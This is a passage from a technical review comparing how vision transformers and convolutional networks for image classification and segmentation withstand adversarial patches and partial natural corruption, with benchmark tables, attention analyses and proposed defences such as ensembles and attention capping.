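The natural test may have favoured DeiT because the corrupted squares lined up with its tokens, whereas mud or glare would cut across them. In the test, each token was either entirely clean or entirely corrupted, while ResNet's filters mixed clean and corrupted pixels along every edge.

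Attacks still fooled DeiT-small more often than ResNet50 when Gu and colleagues varied the method. When the pattern had to produce one particular wrong class, a pattern covering a single token succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50. They also tried changes too faint to notice, which are closer to the bounded attacks in the 14-model benchmark. These changes fooled DeiT-small on 38.7% of images and ResNet50 on 20.9% when spread over 32 × 32 pixels.

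### Attention maps and gradients

The researchers mapped DeiT's attention using attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from successive layers into a single map of the image. In their examples, natural corruption on the main object received little attention, while adversarial tokens drew attention away from the object. ResNet has no attention weights, so they mapped its average feature values instead. Natural corruption barely changed those maps.

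A map of attention weights and a map of feature values measure different things, so the researchers also compared gradients, which they could calculate for both networks. Here the gradient at a pixel measures how strongly a small change there would affect the score of the wrongly predicted class. The table compares the share of the total gradient inside the attacked square with the square's share of the image, which follows from its size:

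| Attacked square | Share of the image | Share of ResNet50's gradient | Share of DeiT-small's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.51% | 0.55% | 2.21% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 2.04% | 2.08% | 6.31% |

ResNet50's gradient inside the square was about what you would expect from its area alone, while DeiT-small's was three to four times as high. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the smaller square in 9.6% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet50.

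The attacked token clearly had extra influence on DeiT, but about 98% of the gradient still lay elsewhere. In their mathematical account, Gu and colleagues describe the weight on an attacked token as close to 1. The gradients don't show such dominance, but they don't rule it out either, because a gradient measures the effect of a further small change, not the weight a token already has. Averages of the attention weights would be better evidence than the example maps.

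The evidence on natural corruption is even weaker because the gradients were too noisy to use. The claim that DeiT's attention skips damaged tokens is therefore based on example images. The error rates are consistent with this claim, but they don't measure the attention weights.

### Position and alignment

Gu and colleagues also attacked each of the 196 positions separately. DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere, while ResNet was most vulnerable in the centre. To test whether this was because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, they repeated the attacks on images with objects in the corners. ResNet was still most vulnerable in the centre. DeiT remained about equally vulnerable everywhere when they used only images with central objects.

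This matches the 14-model benchmark, where SegFormer's losses hardly depended on the position of the attacked square.

The attacks on DeiT also depended on the pattern lining up with a token. The researchers moved finished patterns without optimising them again. After a shift of one pixel, the pattern fooled DeiT-small on about 0.3% of images, but after a shift of 16 pixels, the width of one token, it fooled the network on about 8%. For DeiT-tiny, the figures were about 2% and 29%. For both ResNets, they stayed below 1% after either shift.

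An attacker who can't line the pattern up with the tokens therefore loses some of the advantage. When the researchers optimised patterns at random positions, DeiT-small's error rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than ResNet's. A poster seen from a moving car would rarely stay lined up with the tokens.

### How far a convolution reaches

The other half of the explanation is that convolutional networks are harder to attack from a distance, because distant pixels have little effect on each output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) quantified this effect in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They define the effective receptive field as the pixels that noticeably influence an output, and measure influence by the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel.

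Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the output. Along one dimension, two layers of filters three positions wide connect five input positions to each output, through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. As more layers are added, the counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of k × k filters with equal weights, moving one position at a time, the curve has a standard deviation of

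√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

while the theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With 3 × 3 filters, 24 layers give a standard deviation of 4 pixels in a field 49 pixels wide. With 96 layers, the field is 193 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 8. Making the network four times as deep roughly quadruples the theoretical reach but only doubles the effective one.

Luo and colleagues then measured a convolutional network trained to segment street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 × 505 pixels, but its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels across covers 7% of the theoretical area. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that a gap of 50 pixels protected FCN almost completely.

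Dilated convolution and reducing the resolution between layers widen the effective receptive field, and whole-image pooling, as in PSPNet, brings in information from outside it. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues point out that their convolutional networks aren't purely convolutional and describe PSPNet as having an attention mechanism.

Unlike SegFormer's attention weights, PSPNet's pooling weights are fixed, so an attacker can raise the feature values that enter the average or cover more positions, but can't increase the weight on any position. This might explain why PSPNet held up fairly well against the benchmark's smaller square but collapsed under the larger one, while SegFormer failed against both.

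### Segmentation networks with and without attention

The outcome could be different for segmentation than for classification. DeiT produces one label per image, so a damaged token does no harm if the rest of the network gives it no weight. A segmentation network still has to label that token's pixels. But an attacker has to change thousands of labels to do much damage, instead of just one.

SegFormer is also built differently from DeiT. It starts with small tokens, merges them over four stages, and combines the outputs of all four to label the pixels. In the early stages, it compares each token with merged groups of tokens instead of with every token. DeiT's results are therefore only indirect evidence about SegFormer.

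Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, tested the explanation on segmentation itself. They placed an adversarial patch of 150 × 150 pixels in a corner of images from ADE20K and optimised it to produce a false segmentation of their choice. In the "Permute" attack, every class in the image turns into a class that isn't there. In the "Strip" attack, the target is a set of stripes unrelated to the scene. The scores are the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's target, in per cent, so a high score means that the attack worked:

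| Segmentation head and backbone | Attention | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | none | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| FCN, ResNet101 | none | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | none | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| UPerNet, Swin | local | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| SeMask, Swin | local | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet50 | global | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| SegFormer | global | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Segmenter, ViT | global | 74.6 | 64.2 |
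| UPerNet, DeiT | global | 79.2 | 85.1 |

The study gives inconsistent values for some networks. The largest discrepancy is in the Strip score of the Nonlocal network, which appears as both 38.7 and 28.7. Whichever values one uses, networks with global attention are the most vulnerable and those without attention are the least.

The best comparison is between the three networks that use the same head, UPerNet, to turn features into labels. The Permute score was 5.9 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone, and 20.8 with Swin, a transformer that applies attention only within small windows. It was 79.2 with DeiT, whose attention covers the whole image.

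Two other networks help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer design. PoolFormer is laid out like a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention, and it was nearly as hard to attack as the convolutional networks. The Nonlocal network adds global attention to a convolutional backbone and was much easier to attack. Vulnerability was therefore more closely associated with attention than with whether a network was a transformer or convolutional.

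Yuan and colleagues also mapped the effective receptive fields of three of the networks, averaging over 1,000 images. The field was fairly small for ConvNeXt, moderate for SeMask with Swin and nearly the whole image for Segmenter with ViT. The networks with larger fields were more vulnerable.

The damage reached far beyond the patch. On pixels outside it, the Permute attack lowered SegFormer's accuracy from 82.1% to 7.6%, and that of UPerNet with Swin from 82.3% to 41.6%. The patch's position mattered little for SegFormer, whose Permute score was between 46.6 and 49.3 with the patch in a corner and 52.4 with it in the centre.

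### The same test on driving images

Yuan and colleagues repeated the attack on Cityscapes with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels in the bottom right corner, this time accepting any wrong label. The scores are now mIoU against the true labels, so a low score means more damage:

| Network | Attention | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | global | 78.6 | 23.6 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet50 | global | 76.1 | 25.5 |
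| UPerNet, Swin | local | 78.9 | 35.6 |
| SeMask, Swin | local | 79.1 | 37.8 |

The Nonlocal network lost nearly as much as SegFormer despite its convolutional backbone, which supports the idea that attention caused much of SegFormer's loss in the 14-model benchmark. But the two Swin networks also lost more than half their score, and the test includes no network without attention, so it can't show how much less a purely convolutional network would have lost.

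Experiments that change the attention weights directly give further support to this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues limited the weight that any one token could receive, attacks did less damage to all the networks they tested. But smoothing the weights barely helped SegFormer, although it had helped DeiT in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

All of these segmentation tests used attacks, so they don't show whether attention also explains SegFormer's low losses under noise. A direct test would be to train two segmentation networks that are identical except that one uses pooling in place of attention, then compare their accuracy inside and outside noisy blocks and measure how much weight clean positions give to noisy tokens.

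### Results that complicate the explanation

Attention doesn't always make a network easier to attack. Gu and colleagues found Swin as robust as the convolutional networks in their classification tests, and they suggest that its windows prevent a single token from influencing the whole image at once. In Yuan and colleagues' segmentation tests, Swin was clearly more vulnerable than ConvNeXt with the same head, so classification results don't always carry over to segmentation.

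MLP-Mixer is a classifier that divides images into tokens, as DeiT does, but has no attention. It mixes information across the whole image with weights that stay the same for every image. Attacking one token fooled it on 31.4% of images, close to the 30.6% for ResNet50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small. This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes from weights that an attacker can change through the image, not just from mixing information over long distances.

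Networks without self-attention can also fail badly. PSPNet failed badly under the benchmark's larger square, and in the tests by Shekhar and colleagues, BiSeNetV2 lost slightly more to its own patch than SegFormer did. Weights that depend on the image are one way a small region can control distant labels, but there must be others.

Training complicates the comparison further. Gu and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and attacked each with a single patch. The patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images when they used weight standardisation, which rescales the filters during training, and on 71.1% when they added group normalisation, which rescales the features. This difference of 20 points within one convolutional design is about two thirds of the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

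Training can even change a network's reach. In Luo and colleagues' street-scene network, it widened the effective field from 100 to 150 pixels. Only Gu and colleagues matched their networks in both size and training. Yuan and colleagues used the standard settings of a public software framework and don't describe matching their networks in size or pretraining, and the 14-model benchmark used networks that others had already trained. The evidence that attention itself matters is therefore strongest for classification, while for segmentation some of the gap could still come from how the networks were trained.

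### Larger and newer segmenters

Yuan and colleagues' results cover more transformers than the two small SegFormers in the benchmark. Segmenter and UPerNet with DeiT, which both use plain global attention, were more vulnerable than SegFormer on ADE20K. SegFormer is therefore not an unusually weak transformer, at least under this attack.

Their tests don't include Mask2Former or networks built on DINOv2, two of the newer designs in the BRAVO challenge. DINOv2 is a plain transformer with global attention, so if the explanation is right, a small attacked region could change its labels across the whole image. But DINOv2's pre-training differs greatly from DeiT's, and the BRAVO results suggest that pre-training can greatly affect robustness.

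Mask2Former's vulnerability is harder to predict. The BRAVO version has a Swin backbone, which suggests moderate vulnerability. Its decoder adds another kind of attention, in which learned queries gather information only from the regions that the network currently assigns to each object or class. This restriction could keep a perturbation from spreading, but an attacker might be able to change the regions themselves. The BRAVO scores can't show how vulnerable either design is to attack, because the challenge's raindrops and flares were not computed to cause errors.

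## How partial and whole-image corruption differ

Most robustness tests of segmentation corrupt the whole image. This leaves the network no clean pixels to use, and a single score can't show whether errors spread. Under natural corruption, whole-image tests broadly agree with partial tests about SegFormer but do not reliably predict smaller differences between networks. Whole-image attacks are even less informative about partial attacks, because at the usual strength they make almost every network fail completely.

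### Whole-image tests of natural corruption

Kamann and Rother established the method for these tests by applying 19 types of corruption to images from Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, producing almost 400,000 corrupted images. More accurate versions of DeepLabV3+ were usually also more robust. On Cityscapes, replacing its weakest backbone with its best raised mIoU from 72.0% to 78.6% on clean images and from 26.9% to 50.2% under simulated camera noise. Some other networks did not follow this pattern. GSCNN had the highest clean score, 80.9%, but scored only 5.5% under Gaussian noise, less than DeepLabV3+ with its weakest backbone.

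They also retrained DeepLabV3+ with one component changed at a time, a control that the 14-model benchmark lacks. Dilated convolutions and a link that carries early features directly to the later layers each improved robustness to many types of corruption. A module designed by automated search for the best accuracy on clean images made the network much less robust.

Corruption that covers the whole image can still be uneven. Kamann and Rother's simulated lens blur gets stronger away from the centre of the image, and their camera noise varies with brightness. This may leave the network some nearly clean pixels. The best DeepLabV3+ model scored 76.4% under lens blur and 60.4% under Gaussian blur, but the gap may only reflect a milder lens blur.

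*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers far more networks, testing 76 trained segmentation models across four datasets and 15 types of corruption. Its robustness score is a network's lowest mIoU under any one type of corruption. In the main results, on ADE20K, networks with transformer backbones were clearly more robust than those with convolutional ones. Size mattered less than design, and robustness had improved more slowly over the years than clean accuracy.

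The division into transformers and convolutional networks is questionable, though. The benchmark lists InternImage, its most robust network under corruption, among the transformer backbones, but InternImage is built from deformable convolutions, whose sampling positions depend on the image. Its result may be better evidence for the value of adapting to the image than for the robustness of transformers.

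### Whether the rankings carry over

SegFormer's advantage under partial noise fits the whole-image results for transformers. A closer comparison is possible for PSPNet and ICNet, which both Kamann and Rother and Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested on Cityscapes. Two DeepLab networks are near matches, since one study used DeepLabV3+ and the other DeepLabV3 with similar backbones. The whole-image scores are mIoU averaged over severities (the first three for noise, all five for snow). The partial scores are accuracies at severity 3 with half the image corrupted:

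| Network | Noise, whole image | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, whole image | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab, ResNet | 13.2 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepLab, MobileNet | 6.4 | 36.3 | 64.4 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 63.9 |
| PSPNet | 11.0 | 35.3 | 70.9 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 63.6 |
| ICNet | 8.4 | 37.5 | 58.1 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 48.1 |

The studies used different scores, image sizes and trained weights, so only the order of the networks can be compared. PSPNet beat ICNet under both whole-image corruptions and outside the corrupted blocks, but did worse than ICNet inside them. This is surprising because the score inside the blocks, not the one outside, should approach the whole-image score as the corrupted area grows. The two DeepLab networks rank in the same order on whole-image corruption as inside the blocks for both corruptions, including MobileNet's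 small lead under snow.

Four networks are too few to show whether a whole-image ranking holds for a partly corrupted image, but their results give no reason to assume it does. The ranking can also change with the size of the corrupted area within a single study. In the 14-model benchmark, the DeepLabV3 networks performed about as well as SegFormer when snow covered a small part of the image, but worse than SegFormer as the snow covered more of it. A whole-image test would have shown only the difference at full coverage. In Gu and colleagues' matched classification tests, by contrast, the transformer led at every size of corrupted area, including the whole image.

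Networks might rank differently under partial and whole-image corruption because the two test different abilities. A network that uses clean surroundings well loses that advantage when the whole image is corrupted, and its performance then depends on how much it can recover from damaged pixels.

### The size of the attacker's budget

An attacker's budget depends on the area as well as the bound. If S pixels may change, each with three colour values, and no value may move by more than ε, then the largest possible overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is

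ε × √(3S)

The table applies this formula to the attacks in the 14-model benchmark and to a common whole-image attack, assuming images of 512 × 1024 pixels and values from 0 to 1:

| Attacked area | ε | Colour values that may change | Largest overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 8/255 | 1,572,864 | 39 |
| 200 × 200 square | 32/255 | 120,000 | 43 |
| 200 × 200 square | 16/255 | 120,000 | 22 |
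| 100 × 100 square | 32/255 | 30,000 | 22 |
| 100 × 100 square | 16/255 | 30,000 | 11 |

By this measure, the strongest attack in the benchmark has about the same budget as a whole-image attack with a quarter of its bound. To match the budget of a whole-image attack with bound ε, a square covering a share r of the image needs a bound of ε/√r, which is about 29/255 for the larger square and 58/255 for the smaller one.

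Partial and whole-image attacks with equal budgets can do different amounts of harm. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that whole-image attacks with a bound of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models to 0.00% on Cityscapes. The benchmark's larger square, at 32/255, left PSPNet with 6% accuracy outside the square but DeepLabV3-ResNet with 37%, even with errors accumulated over three attacks.

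The trained weights and the attacks differ between these studies, but the contrast makes sense. A whole-image attack can alter every object directly, so it doesn't need a change in one place to influence labels elsewhere. An attack on a small square does depend on that influence, which seems to be much weaker in DeepLabV3 than in PSPNet. The whole-image score of zero doesn't show this difference.

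*SemSegBench & DetecBench* has the same problem on a larger scale. Whole-image attacks that could change each value by up to 8/255 made nearly all the networks fail, so the scores could not be used to compare them. Differences reappeared when the attacks instead limited the overall size of the perturbation. Under that limit, networks with higher clean scores were generally more robust, and SegFormer with a large backbone was robust to some extent.

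These results do not predict SegFormer's severe losses when only a small square of the image is attacked. Under the tighter test, it failed, as did almost every other model, and under the looser one, its larger versions did comparatively well. But the 14-model benchmark tested only the two smallest SegFormers, so size may explain part of the difference.

### Why one whole-image attack isn't enough

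The attacker's goals for different pixels also conflict in a whole-image attack. The attacker can change more colour values, but a single search can still get stuck, and a network may look robust only because that search works poorly on it. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that this had happened with networks trained to resist attacks. These networks were reported to be robust and almost as accurate as normal ones on clean images, whereas in image classification robustness usually comes with lower accuracy.

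Halmosi and colleagues tested ten attacks on 22 networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which each training step attacks the current network and then trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Two of the attacks were their own, four came from Croce, Singh and Hein's *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, and the other four came from earlier work.

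The attacks are designed to increase different quantities. One of Croce and colleagues' four attacks ignores pixels that are already misclassified so that they don't influence the search. DAG, an older attack, also uses only the pixels that are still correctly classified at each step. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' multi-attack method drops successfully attacked pixels for the same reason, but only between attacks, and it never restores them. In DAG, a pixel that returns to its correct label becomes a target again, and the attack produces a single image containing all the remaining errors.

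Other attacks minimize the size of the perturbation. ALMAProx looks for the smallest one that makes 99% of the labels wrong, and Halmosi and colleagues then clipped the result to the bound. No attack was the strongest against every network, so they ran all ten on each image and kept the most successful.

These are their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, in per cent. DDC-AT, PGD and SegPGD are different methods of adversarial training:

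| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 93.1 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, half the images attacked | 92.8 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 0.0 |
| PGD, half attacked | 92.5 | 0.0 | 61.9 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 91.8 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD, all attacked | 83.8 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 83.3 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

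Training on equal parts clean and attacked images gave no protection, although the DDC-AT and SegPGD papers had reported robustness with that mixture. Training only on attacked images helped but halved the mIoU on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues used the published DDC-AT networks, but they had to train the SegPGD networks themselves because the originals weren't public, so the SegPGD results may not exactly match those of the original networks.

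The 69.8% accuracy in the last row is also misleadingly high because large classes such as road dominate pixel accuracy. The network's mIoU under attack was only 20.3%. On Pascal VOC, where much of each picture is background, the same kind of PSPNet classified 46.2% of all pixels correctly under attack but only 9.1% of non-background pixels.

Halmosi and colleagues call this a size bias, because small objects are often easy to attack even when large ones are robust. Of the networks tested, Croce and colleagues' had the highest pixel accuracy under attack, but they did badly on mIoU calculated for each image and then averaged, which gives small objects more weight. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' outside accuracy also weights every pixel equally, so it can be high even when small objects are segmented badly.

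### The worst case for a test set, an image or a pixel

After running several attacks, researchers have to combine the results, and the three common ways of doing so can give very different scores. Suppose two attacks, A and B, leave these percentages of pixels correct in two images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Attack B | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct under both attacks | 20 | 20 | 20 |

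*SemSegBench & DetecBench* scores each attack on the whole test set and reports the lowest score, which is 50% here. Halmosi and colleagues, like Croce and colleagues, use the more harmful attack for each image. Here they would use A for the first image and B for the second, which averages 35%. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues count a pixel as correct only if the model labels it correctly under both attacks, which gives 20%.

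Choosing the most damaging attack separately for each image, rather than once for all images, can lower pixel accuracy but never raise it. The same is true of choosing it for each pixel rather than for each image. A network tested per pixel will therefore tend to look weaker than one tested per image, even if they are equally robust.

The test-set score measures how much harm the most effective attack method does when the attacker must use the same method on every image. It suits comparisons between attack methods, or between types of weather, where nobody picks the worst type for each image.

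The per-image score is the one to report for claims about what an attacker could do to a car's view of one scene, such as the claim that a perturbation can wipe out most of a street scene. Each value comes from an actual attacked image, so the errors it counts all occur at once.

The per-pixel score indicates how far an individual label can be trusted, but not how many labels are wrong in any one image.

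None of the three scores proves that a network is safe, because a stronger attack could lower all of them. Halmosi and colleagues' attacks did this to networks with published claims of robustness.

Researchers usually average results for natural corruption, as Kamann and Rother do over severities, so those scores aren't directly comparable with these worst cases.

### Training on one kind and testing on the other

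Robustness to whole-image perturbations carries over to partial ones if the bound stays the same. A perturbation that is zero outside a small square is still a whole-image perturbation, so a network that withstands every whole-image change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of that size within a small square. This guarantee doesn't cover partial attacks with a looser bound, as in the 14-model benchmark, or with practically no bound, as with a printed patch.

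A toy example shows how the two kinds of robustness can come apart. Two simple networks each calculate a score from 100 colour values, and the label changes if the score falls by more than 6. The first network gives each value a weight of 0.01. The second gives one value a weight of 0.5 and ignores the others. An attacker can either change all the values by up to 8 steps or change a single value by up to 200:

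| Network | All values, 8 steps each | One value, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight spread over 100 values | score falls by 8, label changes | score falls by 2, label holds |
| Weight on one value | score falls by 4, label holds | score falls by 100, label changes |

To resist a faint change across the whole image, a model needs the weights on its input values to have a small total, whereas resisting a strong change in one place requires that no small group of values has much weight. Adversarial training with faint whole-image perturbations encourages a small total but does not directly penalise concentrating weight on a few values. Self-attention could make the problem worse because an attacker can shift its weights.

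Such training could still help against local attacks. If it made a network less sensitive everywhere, a strong change in a small area would also do less harm. The argument shows only that this benefit isn't guaranteed, and the 14-model benchmark can't show whether it exists because none of its networks had adversarial training. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which presents a dataset of patches for testing image classifiers, states that the only way to assess a model's robustness to patches is to make patches and test them on that model.

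Some evidence suggests that robustness also transfers in the other direction, from training on partly altered images to whole-image tests. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided street images into irregular cells and gave some of the cells the texture of a painting. They trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B1 from scratch on these images. Both models became more robust to whole-image corruption and to attacks, though less so than when every cell was repainted. Because the training images had altered textures rather than added noise or dirt, the result is only a hint about what training on partial corruption would achieve.

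### An experiment with matched budgets

None of these studies runs both partial and whole-image tests on the same segmentation networks with matched budgets. The 14-model benchmark's software can already run most of this experiment for natural corruption, because setting the corruption ratio to 1 corrupts every block. Testing the same networks at ratios from 0.1 to 1, with the same severities and score, would show where the rankings change.

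An additional experiment would measure how much clean surroundings help. Researchers could corrupt a few blocks in each image and score only those blocks, once with the rest of the image clean and once with it corrupted too. The scored pixels would be identical in both versions, so any difference in accuracy would come from the surroundings.

Attacks could cover 2%, 8%, 25% and 100% of the image. Each area would be tested once with the same ε and once with ε/√r, where r is the fraction of the image attacked, to keep the perturbation's overall size constant. Every test would need the same number of attacks and steps, and the worst case would be reported both per image and per pixel. Scoring the same pixels outside the partial attack areas each time would keep the comparison fair, although the whole-image attack would still alter those pixels directly.

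The networks should include two that differ only in whether they had adversarial training on whole images. If the adversarially trained network lost much less accuracy than the other under faint whole-image attacks but just as much under a strong change to a small square, its robustness would not have carried over to local attacks. If it lost less in both tests, that would mean whole-image training also offers some protection against local attacks.

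## Ways to improve robustness to both kinds of corruption

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues' ensemble, which averages the outputs of two networks, is the only defence here with segmentation results for both local noise and local attacks. Other methods limit attention weights, look for wrong labels, hide parts of the image or add local damage to the training images, but most have evidence for only one kind of corruption.

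Results against attacks mean little unless the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

### Averaging a convolutional network and a SegFormer

The ensemble takes a weighted average of two networks' class probabilities at each pixel:

g = γ × f1 + (1 − γ) × f2

In this formula, f1 is a convolutional network that is fairly robust to local attacks, f2 is SegFormer-B0 or B1, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues paired each SegFormer with DeepLabV3-ResNet, DeepLabV3-MobileNet, BiSeNet-R101 and DDRNet23, without retraining any of them.

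They measured two errors, each relative to the network that should do better in that test:

- natural error = (accuracy of f2 − accuracy of g) / accuracy of f2, inside blocks of Gaussian noise that cover half the image
- adversarial error = (accuracy of f1 − accuracy of g) / accuracy of f1, outside the attacked square, after five attacks with a bound of 16/255

An error of zero means that the ensemble matches the better network, though the corruption may still harm both. Inside the strongest noise, SegFormer-B1 scored 42.2 and DeepLabV3-ResNet scored 16.3, so DeepLabV3-ResNet alone would have a natural error of 0.61.

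At γ = 0.4, the ensembles kept most of the convolutional network's robustness to attack and had a much lower natural error. The effect was clearest with the two DeepLabV3 networks. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall, and with a well-chosen γ the ensemble beat both members. The researchers attacked the ensemble itself at each value of γ, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

It is unclear which network gets the larger weight at γ = 0.4. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues write that a larger γ makes the ensemble more robust to natural corruption and more vulnerable to attack. Their equation implies the opposite, because only the convolutional network remains at γ = 1. This conflict appears in both the preprint and the journal article. The preprint's captions also identify f1 as the convolutional network and f2 as SegFormer.

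The choice matters. Suppose that an attack makes SegFormer give a car pixel a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for car, while the convolutional network still gives 0.2 for road and 0.8 for car:

| Weight on SegFormer | Road | Car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | car |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | road |

If SegFormer has 60% of the weight, it determines the ensemble's prediction for every pixel on which it is certain, even when it is wrong. Such an ensemble probably would not keep most of its robustness to attack, since SegFormer alone lost about 95% of its accuracy after five attacks. When explaining the two errors, the researchers also describe f1 as the network that does best under natural corruption, so they may have swapped the two names. The good result at 0.4 therefore probably came from an ensemble that gave SegFormer 40% of the weight. Anyone who reuses the method should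 check this in the released code or try both settings.

The ensemble's convolutional member also limits its robustness to attack. DeepLabV3-ResNet lost 41% of its accuracy outside the larger square after three attacks, so an ensemble that only matched it would still lose a lot. An attacker has to find one perturbation that works against both networks, which is harder than fooling SegFormer alone but not impossible. Aggarwal and colleagues optimised OmniPatch on SegFormer and a convolutional network together, and it harmed both.

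The natural-corruption test used only Gaussian noise, where SegFormer's lead is largest. Under the strongest snow, both DeepLabV3 networks scored slightly higher than SegFormer-B1 inside the corrupted blocks, so adding SegFormer may help less there.

The main drawback is having to run two networks on every image. If each takes 10 milliseconds and they run one after the other, the system processes 50 images per second instead of 100. Running them side by side avoids the delay but needs more hardware.

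### Smoothing and capping attention

If attacks succeed by drawing attention to a few tokens, limiting the attention those tokens can get should help. Gu and colleagues divide every attention score by a temperature greater than 1 before turning the scores into weights.

In the earlier example, one of the 196 tokens had a score of 8 and the others had scores of 0, so that token received 94% of the weight. It would receive 22% with T = 2 and 3.7% with T = 4.

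On ImageNet, smoothing made DeiT harder to fool with a patch and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images. It also helped LeViT, which combines convolutions with attention, but it barely changed Swin, which already limits attention to small windows. However, smoothing sets no upper limit on a token's weight. At T = 2, an attacker who could raise the token's score from 8 to 16 would restore its weight to 94%.

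Yuan and colleagues set a firm limit. Their attention refinement first squeezes each score into a fixed range:

new score = ½ × (z / (1 + |z|) + 1) × L, where L = ln((N − 1) × t / (1 − t))

N is the number of tokens and t is the largest weight any one token may receive. The new scores run from 0 to L, so a token gets the most weight, exactly t, when its own score is L and all the others are 0. Yuan and colleagues chose t = 0.3. With 196 tokens, L is about 4.4, and the token with a score of 8 would get 3.5% of the weight instead of 94%.

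The second part of the method randomly drops half of the attention weights. Networks normally use dropout only during training, but here it stays on afterwards so that the network sometimes ignores the attacked tokens.

The table compares smoothing and refinement under the "Permute" attack on ADE20K described earlier, where a lower Permute score means a less successful attack. All scores are in per cent, and some of the original networks' Permute scores differ from those given earlier because of the study's inconsistencies:

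| Network | Clean, original | Clean, smoothed | Clean, refined | Permute, original | Permute, smoothed | Permute, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet50 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 14.6 |
| Segmenter, ViT | 49.7 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.4 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.6 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |

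Refinement reduced the attack's success more than smoothing did in all five networks, and it lowered clean mIoU by less than one point. Smoothing lowered Segmenter's clean mIoU by almost five points. But UPerNet with DeiT still had a Permute score of 51.7 after refinement, while networks without attention scored below 10 in the same study. A low Permute score shows only that the attacker failed to get a particular false segmentation, so the labels may still be wrong in other ways.

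The cap applies to each token separately, but a patch can cover many tokens. If ten of 196 tokens had the maximum score and the rest had the minimum, those ten would share 82% of the weight, although none would exceed 30%. This may be why refinement works less well against larger patches. On SegFormer, it reduced the Permute score by 57% for a patch 100 pixels wide but by only 23% for one 175 pixels wide.

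Yuan and colleagues tested their method with ten kinds of attack, including Attention-Fool, which targets attention scores directly. Random dropout can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the gradient changes from run to run and an attacker must average over many runs to get a reliable one. This is a minor concern here because dropout contributed little to the result. On SegFormer, the cap alone lowered the Permute score from 49.3 to 34.1, and adding dropout lowered it only slightly further, to 33.7.

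Neither study tested its defence against natural corruption, and both methods could make a network worse at handling it. Attention may resist noise by giving damaged tokens very little weight, but evening out the weights limits this. If a noisy token has a score of −8 and a clean one has a score of 0, the noisy token gets about 1/3,000 of the clean token's weight without the cap and about 1/7 with it. The network may adjust its scores during training, so the real effect could be smaller. Running the 14-model benchmark's noise test on SegFormer with and without refinement would show whether protection against attacks reduces robustness to noise.

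### Finding the labels that an attack has changed

Nakka and Salzmann leave the segmentation network unchanged and add a detector that uses its internal features to find the pixels whose predicted labels the attack changed, rather than the pixels the attacker perturbed. In an indirect attack, the mislabelled pixels keep their original colours, so the image itself shows no sign of the attack there.

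At each layer of the network, the researchers calculate the average feature vector μ of every class from training images. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features usually vary around those averages. A pixel with feature vector x then gets the score

largest value over all classes of −(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

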